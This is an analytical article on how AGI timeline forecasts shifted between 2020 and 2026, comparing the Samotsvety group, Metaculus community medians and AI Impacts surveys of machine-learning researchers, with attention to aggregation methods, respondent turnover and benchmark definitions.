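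Those two also gave no date for a 90% chance of AGI. The group's average for that date, 2164, leaves them out, so it makes the forecasters look more certain that AGI would eventually arrive than they were.

The three averages therefore span five years. The group didn't publish a median for September 2022, so comparing this spread with the revision requires estimating one. If the yearly chance is constant, 32% over 20 years implies 50% after 36 years, in 2058. Fitting the 73% for 2100 as well puts the median in the early 2060s. So the median moved by about 20 years, roughly four times the gap between the averages. On Atkinson's curve, the probability for 2042 is just under 50%, which is still about double the September 2022 odds, so the forecast moved whichever average is used.

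The group had also averaged its forecasts differently in 2022. It dropped the highest and lowest, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds (the nth root of the product of n odds). Applying that method to the January table gives 30%, 64% and 82% for the three dates, each within about a point of the plain averages.

A change of membership is harder to rule out. Samotsvety described the two sets of forecasters as very similar, and eight people took part in some way both times. If those eight supplied the January forecasts, three of the September forecasters were missing. Suppose all three had given AGI a 10% chance within 20 years, the lowest figure anyone gave in September, and the other eight had held their January views all along. The September aggregate would then have been about 39%. It was actually 32%, so departures alone can't explain the difference between the two estimates,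 though they could have contributed.

Disagreement within the group was larger than the revision. The medians of F1 and F9 are 26 years apart, even though the forecasters had discussed the same report over several weeks. Members' backgrounds also made some difference. Many belonged to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, so in 2022 Lifland calculated a separate figure for the five who hadn't been heavily involved before joining. They gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for the full group, but a slightly higher chance than the full group by 2100 (77%).

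### News about AI or a change of method?

One of several reasons the group gave for its higher numbers was that it had had more time to think, including about whether its members mostly heard arguments for early AGI. Cotra had the same worry about her own social circle. More thought can justify a revision, but it isn't an observation of AI and could have moved the forecast in either direction. If the members had expected more thinking to raise their numbers, they should have raised them in September.

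They had also come to rely less on historical base rates such as Laplace's law. This rule treats each year of AI research as a trial and uses only the number of failures so far. After *n* years without AGI, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *m* more is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

By 2022, 66 years had passed without AGI since the field got its name in 1956. The chance of no AGI for another 20 years is 67/87, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of AGI by 2042. The same rule gives 54% by 2100. The group also mentioned "semi-informative priors", which refine this idea, for example by counting growth in researchers or computing power instead of calendar years.

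A forecast based on Laplace's law only falls as years pass without AGI, and no product launch can raise it. A forecaster who relies on it less will therefore usually report a higher number, even if nothing has happened. For example, a forecaster might think, from looking at AI directly, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2042. If they give Laplace's 23% three-quarters of the weight, they report 32%. If they later give it only a quarter, they report 51%. This change in weights is enough to produce the whole of Samotsvety's revision, without any change in what the forecaster thinks about AI.

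Giving the base rate less weight may well have been right. A base rate is most useful when nothing else is known about a subject, and by 2022 much was known about AI. But the MATH and MMLU results, which made direct reasoning about AI more informative, were already out before the September estimate. In January, some members still gave the sceptical base rates substantial weight. The others now reasoned through AI progress year by year, including what might slow it down. They considered a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and judged AGI by 2030 roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict.

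The remaining reasons were observations: members had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems and had watched other people build new applications on them, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. The group met on 21 January 2023, 52 days after ChatGPT's launch and 52 days before GPT-4's, and nothing in its revision reflects GPT-4's results.

Forecasters who had followed the research of early 2022 had little reason to change their estimates because of ChatGPT itself. Microsoft's investment was better evidence, because it made continued growth in training compute more likely. Suppose a forecaster had thought such a deal 70% likely by early 2023 if AGI was coming by 2042, and 50% likely otherwise. That likelihood ratio of 1.4 would raise a 32% forecast to 40%. The ratio is generous, because Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019, and it still explains less than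 half of the 18-point rise. The group didn't estimate how much each reason contributed, but the change of method and the new definition together probably account for more of the revision than anything its members had seen AI do.

### Members' later forecasts

Samotsvety doesn't appear to have published a third group estimate, but some of its members have kept forecasting elsewhere. In its review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI put Lifland's median for AGI at around 2031. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecast a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, after they saw AI agents improve at coding faster than they expected.

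The closest thing to a successor group is Sentinel, a team that tries to spot large-scale catastrophes early and respond to them. Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* lists four writers for Sentinel's newsletter: Sempere, Tolga Bilge, Vidur Kapur and a forecaster known as belikewater. All four are Samotsvety members, and the first three took part in the January 2023 exercise. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

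Sentinel includes other forecasters and used a different target, so the change from 2041 to 2028 isn't one group's revision. Superhuman AI is harder to reach than AI that can pass for a well-informed person in conversation, so its date should be the later one. If 2028 is a median and the members who belong to both groups share it, their odds of AGI by 2030 have more than doubled since January 2023, when Samotsvety's average was 31%.

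## Metaculus: when the community median fell

Samotsvety published two estimates four months apart, whereas Metaculus, where anyone can register a forecast, has continuously updated its median for AGI since 2020. Its record can therefore show when opinion moved as well as how far. The medians for its two main questions about when AGI will arrive both fell by more than fifteen years between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Measured in years, most of that fall came before ChatGPT.

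### How hundreds of forecasts become one

On a date question, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates and can change it at any time. Metaculus combines the curves into a "Community Prediction" that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If *n* is a forecast's place in the order from oldest to newest, its weight is proportional to:

e^√n

With 300 forecasters, the newest 22 forecasts have half of the total weight, and with 1,800, the newest 57 do. The median forecast can therefore shift by years within a few days, even if most forecasters don't update theirs.

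This helps the forecast respond to news, but it also favours people who have just changed their minds. Someone whose view hasn't changed since last year has little reason to come back. They can "reaffirm" an old forecast so that it counts as new, but otherwise every newcomer reduces its share of the weight.

### What would count as AGI

Both questions ask when an AI system that meets four criteria will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced":

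| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test of the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize, part of a chatbot contest that no longer runs | Passes a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, with images and audio as well as text |
| Scores 90% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Scores at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average |
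| Reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt |
| Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

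One system has to do all four things and be able to explain what it is doing, so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the stricter definition as too demanding in some ways and too lenient in others. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do remote work or help with scientific research for years without meeting it. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus resolves questions by their written text wherever it can, so an AI that successfully ran a large company would resolve neither question until someone had also tested it on a 1980s video game or a model Ferrari.

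### Both medians, 2020 to 2026

| Date of the forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| A few weeks later | 2036 | – |
| 11 October 2022 | – | 2039 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
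| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| Late January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| Mid- to late 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figures for early 2020 and for the two springs come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which stresses that the weak median had fallen by about 25 years since early 2020. That is correct, but the fall wasn't steady. The median dropped to 2032 within months, around the time developers first got to use GPT-3, then climbed back to 2047 by October 2021 before falling again. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) put forecasters' expectations for AGI at 2035 to 2040, which fits the middle of that climb, although it doesn't specify the question.

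The first reading deserves little weight because only about 20 people had answered the weak question by then, so a few new forecasts could have moved the median by decades. The table has no reading for the general AI question from that year, but 80,000 Hours reports that its median was 50 years away as recently as 2020.

The revision looks much smaller when measured from August 2020. Between then and the end of October 2022, the weak median moved about four years earlier, from 2032 to 2028. Most of the fall in 2022 reversed the previous year's rise. Even so, the expected wait shrank over the whole period from about twelve years to between five and six.

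Nobody has a good explanation for the rise. One guess at the time was that forecasters had expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4 in 2021 and lost confidence when it didn't. Forecasters who had thought GPT-3 would probably have a successor within a year could reasonably have moved their dates later, but fifteen years is a large shift to make because of one delayed product.

### Before ChatGPT, and after GPT-4

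The median for weakly general AI fell by almost 17 years between spring 2022 and spring 2023. About 14 years of that drop, or 85%, came before the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch. The median for general AI fell by almost 26 years, with about 17 years of the drop, or two thirds, coming by the same date. These shares slightly understate the drop before ChatGPT because they count any movement in November as coming after the launch.

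Epoch AI recorded the full Metaculus forecast for general AI on 11 October 2022, when 314 people had contributed. They put the chance of general AI at 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100. The median was 2039, which confirms that the large fall had already happened seven weeks before ChatGPT was released.

The share of the fall that followed GPT-4 is harder to work out because there are no readings between the two launches. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the general median was about seven years earlier than at the end of October. Because the median gives so much weight to new forecasts, GPT-4 could have caused much of that change in ten days. But even if neither median had moved between the end of October and GPT-4's release, GPT-4 could account for only a third of the general median's fall over the year and about 15% of the weak median's.

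Measured in odds, the community's forecast changed about as much before ChatGPT, when the median fell 17 years, as after it, when the median fell nearly nine. Epoch AI's figures imply that in October 2022 the community gave general AI about a 33% chance of arriving by October 2031. By spring 2023 that date was the median, so the chance had risen to 50%, an odds ratio of about 2. For spring 2022 only the median, mid-2057, is available. If the yearly chance was constant, that median implies a 17% chance by October 2031, and going from 17% to 33% is an odds ratio of about 2.4. The true ratio was probably a bit lower, because Metaculus's curves tend to put more probability on the next few years than a constant chance would.

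Forecasters who changed their forecasts in spring and summer 2022 were at least responding to the right events, since the main surprises in language-model research came out between March and June. The second doubling of the odds is harder to justify from ChatGPT and GPT-4 alone, except for forecasters who hadn't been following the research.

### One set of points, three lines

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) started a discussion of how to read the fall. A commenter, Gabe M, plotted every past median for general AI and fitted a straight line. The median had moved earlier by an average of 5.5 years per calendar year. If that continued, the forecast date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025.

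Another commenter, the writer Gwern, noted that the forecasts formed an upside-down V, drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping "like a stone". Gabe M refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. The rate tripled to 16 years per year, and the two dates now met on 31 October 2023.

A third commenter, dsj, saw one large step in early 2022, then a nearly flat but very noisy stretch, and warned that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance.

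The two lines' slopes and meeting dates imply that the first line stood at about 2040 in March 2023, seven years later than the actual median, because it averaged over a rise and a fall. The second stood at about 2033, which matched the median. But its good fit to fifteen months of data did not justify extending it. The community's median for general AI barely moved for at least the next year and a half, going from October 2031 in spring 2023 to July 2031 at the start of 2025. The step description best matched what came next, though dsj missed a second step, when the median fell by about another seven years between October 2022 and March 2023.

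Extending either line also conflicts with the expectation rule, because a forecaster who believed the median would reach 2023 by Halloween should have moved their own forecast to 2023 immediately.

Gwern couldn't see what could have caused a turning point in December 2021. The rise was odd too, because research in 2021 had strongly supported the idea that larger models would keep improving. He said several new systems could explain the turn if it had come after February 2022. A figure from The Decoder resolves most of this puzzle. In spring 2023, it reported that the general median had still been at mid-2057 about a year earlier, so the steep part of the fall probably began in spring 2022. dsj had also noticed that some readings from early 2022 gave later AGI dates than those from the end of 2021.

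Others in the discussion argued about whether people should have changed their forecasts at all. A familiar objection is that anyone who knew the research should have expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 years earlier. One anonymous commenter replied that, before the public could try the models, news about AGI sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct use could show people that GPT-4 worked when IBM's Watson had not. This is a fair defence of a large, late revision by someone who had no good way to judge the earlier reports, but a weaker one for a forecaster who could have read the benchmark results.

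### A different crowd each year

The weak question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, 747 in spring 2023 and about 1,800 in 2026, so most of the people behind the later medians were not in the early 2020 group.

The problem was worst in spring 2022, when the number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month and the median fell from 2042 to 2036. If the 70 newcomers had also made the 70 latest forecasts, they would have had 87% of the total weight. Some existing forecasters certainly updated too, so the newcomers' actual share was smaller. But the median could have fallen by six years without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

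If 70 people signed up because the new papers impressed them, their opinions still carry some information, but people who were unimpressed had no reason to sign up. Forecasts less affected by new members suggest that at least the direction of the move was real. Cotra's individual forecast moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, and the forecast from Samotsvety, whose membership was largely unchanged, moved about twenty years earlier.

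The type of person who forecasts on Metaculus matters as much as turnover. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed gave a median of 2060 on a question with essentially the same criteria as Metaculus's question on general AI. The Metaculus median in October 2022 was 2040. Both groups had good records on short-range questions, yet they were twenty years apart, which is more than the Metaculus median had moved since the spring.

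Forecasters also have little to gain from being careful. Metaculus scores people when a question resolves, so someone who predicted in 2022 that AGI would arrive in 2040 might wait eighteen years for a score. If Metaculus annuls the question because its criteria no longer make sense, nobody gets a score. The platform pays prizes in tournaments, but not on ordinary questions. Predicting an early date on a prominent AI question, however, may win approval from other users straight away. This removes one of the main reasons to trust the platform's shorter AGI timelines, though it doesn't show that forecasters were careless.

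### A third question that doesn't fit

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In March 2023 the forecast was 42.6 months. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post called this inconsistent with the forecasts for weak and general AI, whose medians were about eight years apart at the time and still 69 months apart in The Decoder's reading. Together, the forecasts put superintelligence before general AI, but a superintelligent system should be at least as capable as a general one, so it shouldn't arrive first.

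The objection is weaker than it seems, because the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| | Weak AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2025 | 2026 | 1 year |
| Second future | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| Third future | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2026 and 2032, are six years apart, but the median gap is one year. Someone with these beliefs could give all three answers without contradicting themselves. The robotics criterion could also reconcile them, since a superintelligence that works only on a computer might arrive before any machine can build the Ferrari.

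Real inconsistency is still likely, because different people answer the questions. On Metaculus's list of questions from mid- to late 2026, the gap question has 357 forecasters, while the other two have about 1,800 and 1,900. The median answer to the gap question is now 28 months, but the dates for weak and general AI are 38 months apart. The mismatch has shrunk from more than two years to ten months, so whatever caused it in 2023 now has much less effect.

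### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Researchers at Metaculus examined how well the platform had done on AI questions with known answers. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.207. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

Critics had called the community's performance close to chance, partly because it scored 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. The researchers replied that even ideal probabilities score poorly when outcomes are truly uncertain. They simulated a community whose probabilities were exactly right, and in nearly a quarter of the simulations it scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions.

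The results were better on 88 questions about quantities and dates. The community clearly knew something about AI, since its error on a similar scale was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely.

The Metaculus community may also have expected AI developments too soon. On an early batch of 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. This is weak evidence of a bias, because most of the deadlines were a few months away and developments in one field tend to speed up or slow down together. On the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, by contrast, forecasters expected too little progress.

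None of these scores tests a forecast fifteen years ahead. The researchers warned that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. A crowd can be good at predicting next year's benchmark results and publication counts without having any special insight into when AGI will arrive. One reader of the same March 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the AGI forecasts were no more informative than a coin flip. The record on shorter-term questions doesn't support such a harsh judgment, but it can't rule it out for the two AGI forecasts.

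### January 2026 came and went

Metaculus's 2026 list shows both AGI questions still open for forecasting, so the median date on the weak AGI question, January 2026, passed without a system that met the criteria. By itself, this is only mild evidence that the forecast had moved too far. The community had given a 50% chance that no such system would exist by then. A forecast with the spring 2022 median of 2042 and a constant yearly chance of arrival would have given about 88%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.8 in favour of the older forecast, which is not enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%.

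The criteria explain much of the miss. According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, just short of the required 90%, and placed at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when GPT-4 already seemed to be past it.

The full definition would be harder to meet. Developers train models on enormous collections of web text, so hardly any could show that their training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. The Loebner contest has ended, and although Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent, someone would still have to organise the test. No company earns money by having its general-purpose model explore *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. On some earlier AI questions, progress fell short of forecasters' expectations, apparently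 because nobody had tried the benchmark.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. An OpenAI model had also disproved a central conjecture in geometry. An AI can do this and still not count as "weakly general", which shows how poorly the test now matches the label.

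The forecasters could read the criteria in 2023, though, and their forecasts should have allowed for the time it would take someone to run the tests. They were probably too early about the question as written, and much less so, if at all, about what AI could do. This fits how the forecast date has moved. In the three years to March 2026 it moved 27 months later, to April 2028, according to a copy of Metaculus's list on the Longterm Wiki. The event was still a little over two years away, much as it would be if people thought someone might run the tests in any given year but had no particular year in mind.

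The forecast for general AI also moved later, for reasons more to do with AI itself. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that it went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Companies had begun training models to reason by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. Many people had hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also concluded that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, which is expensive and hard to repeat on the same scale. Wiblin wasn't confident that this explained the change of mood.

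His account was out of date almost immediately. He later called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because AI agents had improved sharply just as he was finishing it. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared repeated forecasts by prominent researchers and forecasters, and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The Metaculus median for general AI also moved three years earlier between late January and the second half of 2026, to 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

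After all this movement, the median date is only eleven months earlier than in spring 2023, when the community gave even odds of AGI by October 2031. The remaining wait has halved, from about eight and a half years to a little over four, almost entirely because time has passed. Three years of new evidence have so far changed the community's estimate very little.

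## Surveys of AI researchers: from 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months

People who forecast AI on Metaculus are unusual because they chose to do so. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts instead surveyed AI researchers directly, few of whom have studied when AGI will arrive. She led surveys in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, with almost identical questions. In the fourteen months between the last two, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) moved from 2060 to 2047.

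### Who answered

The first two surveys covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 of them replied (17%). In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at either conference, at ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%). The 2016 survey was smaller, with 259 answers to the question about high-level machine intelligence, but its response rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys.

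A 15% response rate is normal for a mailing of this size. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues got a 4% response rate in a survey of AI researchers that was about 50% larger.

The bigger worry is that the 15% who replied might think differently from the 85% who didn't. Grace's team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered $50, after a pilot described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that people who were offered payment replied at a higher rate. They then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as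 average to reply.

Citations and time in the field had no significant effect on the forecast date, but region did. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were also a little less likely to reply, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive, so they can't have dominated the result.

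### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and half gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a gamma curve to each set of points. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually misses the third. The researchers then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each calendar year, and the median date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

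Tom Adamczewski tested these steps on the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Curves that pass through all three points gave almost the same result as gamma curves. Using the median respondent's probability instead of the average made a large difference, because people who think AGI is imminent raise the average in the early years and people who think it may never arrive lower it in the later ones. Adamczewski used the median, but had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

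### Six quiet years and then thirteen

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 (9 years away) | 2029 (7) | 2027 (4) |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 (45) | 2060 (38) | 2047 (24) |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 (20) | 2050 (28) | 2037 (14) |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 (122) | 2164 (142) | 2116 (93) |

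Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, which is within the noise of the method. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 result as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

Researchers' forecasts hadn't been getting steadily earlier before 2016 either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the 50% date was around 2040 to 2050. The poll's definition was easier to meet, since it required AI to do most human professions as well as a typical person, so the two results may not conflict. But the headline dates alone would suggest that researchers had become more sceptical while deep learning was taking off.

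The lack of movement in the 2022 survey is more striking because the survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, two years after GPT-3 and after Chinchilla and PaLM. Google announced Minerva while it was open. The Metaculus median had already fallen a long way by then, yet the researchers gave the same date as those surveyed in 2016. AI researchers may have less of an advantage in making these forecasts than it seems. Many who publish at these venues work on subjects far from language models, and a specialist in robot control or optimisation theory may have learned what the models could do at about the same time as everyone else.

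The shift that followed was large in years but moderate in odds. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates of the 2022 survey gives high-level machine intelligence a 33% chance by 2047, the date to which the 2023 respondents gave 50%. The odds ratio is:

(0.50 / 0.50) ÷ (0.33 / 0.67) = 2.0

The true figure is probably a little lower, because these curves tend to rise faster at first. For full automation of labor, the same method also gives a 33% chance by the new median date, 2116. The two revisions were therefore equally large in odds, although one date moved 13 years and the other 48. They were also about as large as Samotsvety's revision, and as the Metaculus community's after October 2022.

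### Comparing like with like

Grace and colleagues changed their list of venues between the two surveys, which could have moved the date without anyone changing their mind. To check, they split the 2023 respondents into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58%) and those who hadn't. For high-level machine intelligence, the two groups' median dates were three months apart. For full automation of labor, they were about six years apart, so the new venues could account for at most a small part of the 48-year shift.

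Chance could more easily explain the shift on the labor question, because only 202 people answered it in 2022. To compare the two years, the researchers used only respondents they had asked for a number of years rather than a probability, and discarded the highest and lowest answers. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence shortened by 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4. The expected wait for full automation shortened by 37.5 years, with an interval of 13 to 62. Both shifts are real, but the size of the second is very uncertain.

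Different people answered each survey, so a change in the mix of respondents could still have contributed. About 39% of the 2023 respondents who gave a region had studied in Asia. If that share had risen by ten percentage points since 2022, the 11-year regional gap would have brought the overall date forward by only about a year. An influx of young researchers wouldn't explain much either, because time in the field made no significant difference.

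The forecasts may also have shifted partly because the mix of respondents changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. After a year of headlines about ChatGPT, researchers who were impressed by it may have been keener to fill in a survey about the future of AI. The participation checks can't rule this out. They show that the 2023 respondents were fairly typical of the field, but the revision also depends on who answered in 2022. The similar response rates make a big change in the mix unlikely, but ruling out a small one would require surveying the same people twice.

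### Two questions, seventy years apart

In all three surveys, the median date for full automation of labor was more than sixty years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The definitions differed, and respondents were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" only in the question about tasks. Before the question about jobs, they had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite being told to ignore it.

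The raw answers to the labor question are even less consistent than the fitted dates. Some respondents were asked how many years it would take for full automation to have a 50% chance of happening, and their typical answer was 70. Others were asked how likely it was within a given number of years, and they typically answered 10% for 50 years and 2% for 20.

As a cross-check, the researchers asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had advanced towards human level in that time. Extending each person's rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until their area reached human-level performance. This is much closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation. But reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, and most respondents thought progress had sped up, which a straight-line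 projection doesn't account for.

Adamczewski combined the two questions and got a median date of 2073. He also found that reports of the survey mentioned the earlier of the two dates far more often than the later one. The combined answers still varied widely. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

All this is a good reason to distrust 2047 as a forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust the change from 2060 to 2047. If a question's wording makes people give dates thirty years too late, it should do so in every survey, and subtracting one survey's date from another's removes most of the error.

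### Which tasks moved

Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys also estimated when narrower tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. For the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the median dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

Researchers' timelines shortened mainly for language tasks, which suggests that they had learned something specific from ChatGPT. If they had only become more excited about AI in general, the forecasts for every task should have moved. Among respondents asked for a number of years, the wait shortened by more than chance would easily explain for seven tasks. Five of those involve language: writing a bestselling novel or story (6 years sooner), answering questions that have no settled answer (5 years sooner), transcribing speech, translating speech in a new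 language, and answering open-ended factual questions. The other two were reconstructing a scene from a new camera angle and outrunning the fastest humans with a two-legged robot. The waits for mastering StarCraft, assembling LEGO, folding laundry and driving trucks hardly changed. These estimates are rough because each task had only about 250 answers.

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence is harder to explain this way. It requires AI that can do every task, so it should arrive no sooner than the slowest one, and the slow tasks hadn't obviously come closer. The expected wait for AI that routinely proves theorems publishable in top mathematics journals was the same in both surveys, though the margin of error was seven years either way. In 2023 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 24 years, but expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical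 problem. They evidently didn't derive the general date from their dates for particular tasks. It probably reflects their overall impression of the field, which a vivid product would influence most.

### When the milestones arrived

One of the tasks was to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given only a specification and some examples of sorted lists. The median forecast was around 2027 in the 2022 survey and around 2025 in the 2023 survey. Models could arguably do this before either survey, and GPT-4 was solving two thirds of the problems in a standard programming test by March 2023, seven months before the second. But the models had seen quicksort many times in training, so they may not meet a strict reading of "given only".

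If the answers are taken at face value, researchers were years behind the abilities of existing systems and had only partly caught up by 2023, but some of the delay comes from the survey format. Half the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they could not say that AI had already achieved a task. The same problem affects the comparison with 2016, in which the forecast dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later by 2023. Grace's team kept tasks on the list whether or not AI had achieved them, and the forecast date for a finished task can only move later because nobody can answer with a year in the past.

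Three other tasks avoid this difficulty because AI clearly couldn't do them in 2023:

| Task | Median date, 2023 survey | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that processes payments, from scratch | 2028 or earlier | By early 2026 at the latest |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | 2026, arguably |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | May 2026 |

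The date for the website is inferred from METR's finding in February 2026 that a leading model could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. The mathematics is better documented. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had that month disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The survey's example of an open problem was a Millennium Prize problem. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

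If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 27 years implies about a 7% chance of arrival within the first three. The researchers were therefore badly surprised, and by the kind of task whose forecast they hadn't changed after ChatGPT. But these tasks were selected because AI has done them, which favours early arrivals. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, including physical ones such as wiring a house, which respondents expected AI to be able to do in 2040.

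### Polls since 2023

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". They had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. Until they are published, the survey series can't show whether researchers' forecasts kept moving earlier.

Other polls are poor substitutes. The Forecasting Research Institute launched an expert panel in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three rounds. The experts predicted that 23% of the panel would later choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality, but this was widely quoted as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected its wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. In the round on science, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and another quarter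 gave 10% or less.

Half of the entrants in the 2025 forecasting contest that Epoch AI reviewed expected high-level machine intelligence, as Grace defined it, by 2030. However, they had volunteered to forecast AI, and most of those with experience in the field had five years or less. The gap between 2030 and the 2047 forecast in Grace's 2023 survey is probably due as much to who enters such contests as to the year or so of progress after the survey.

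*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) has the closest thing to a new date from a broader group of experts. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050. That is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task and 66 years earlier than its date for machines that can do every job. The new question is about jobs but leaves out physical work, so neither comparison shows which way opinion has moved.

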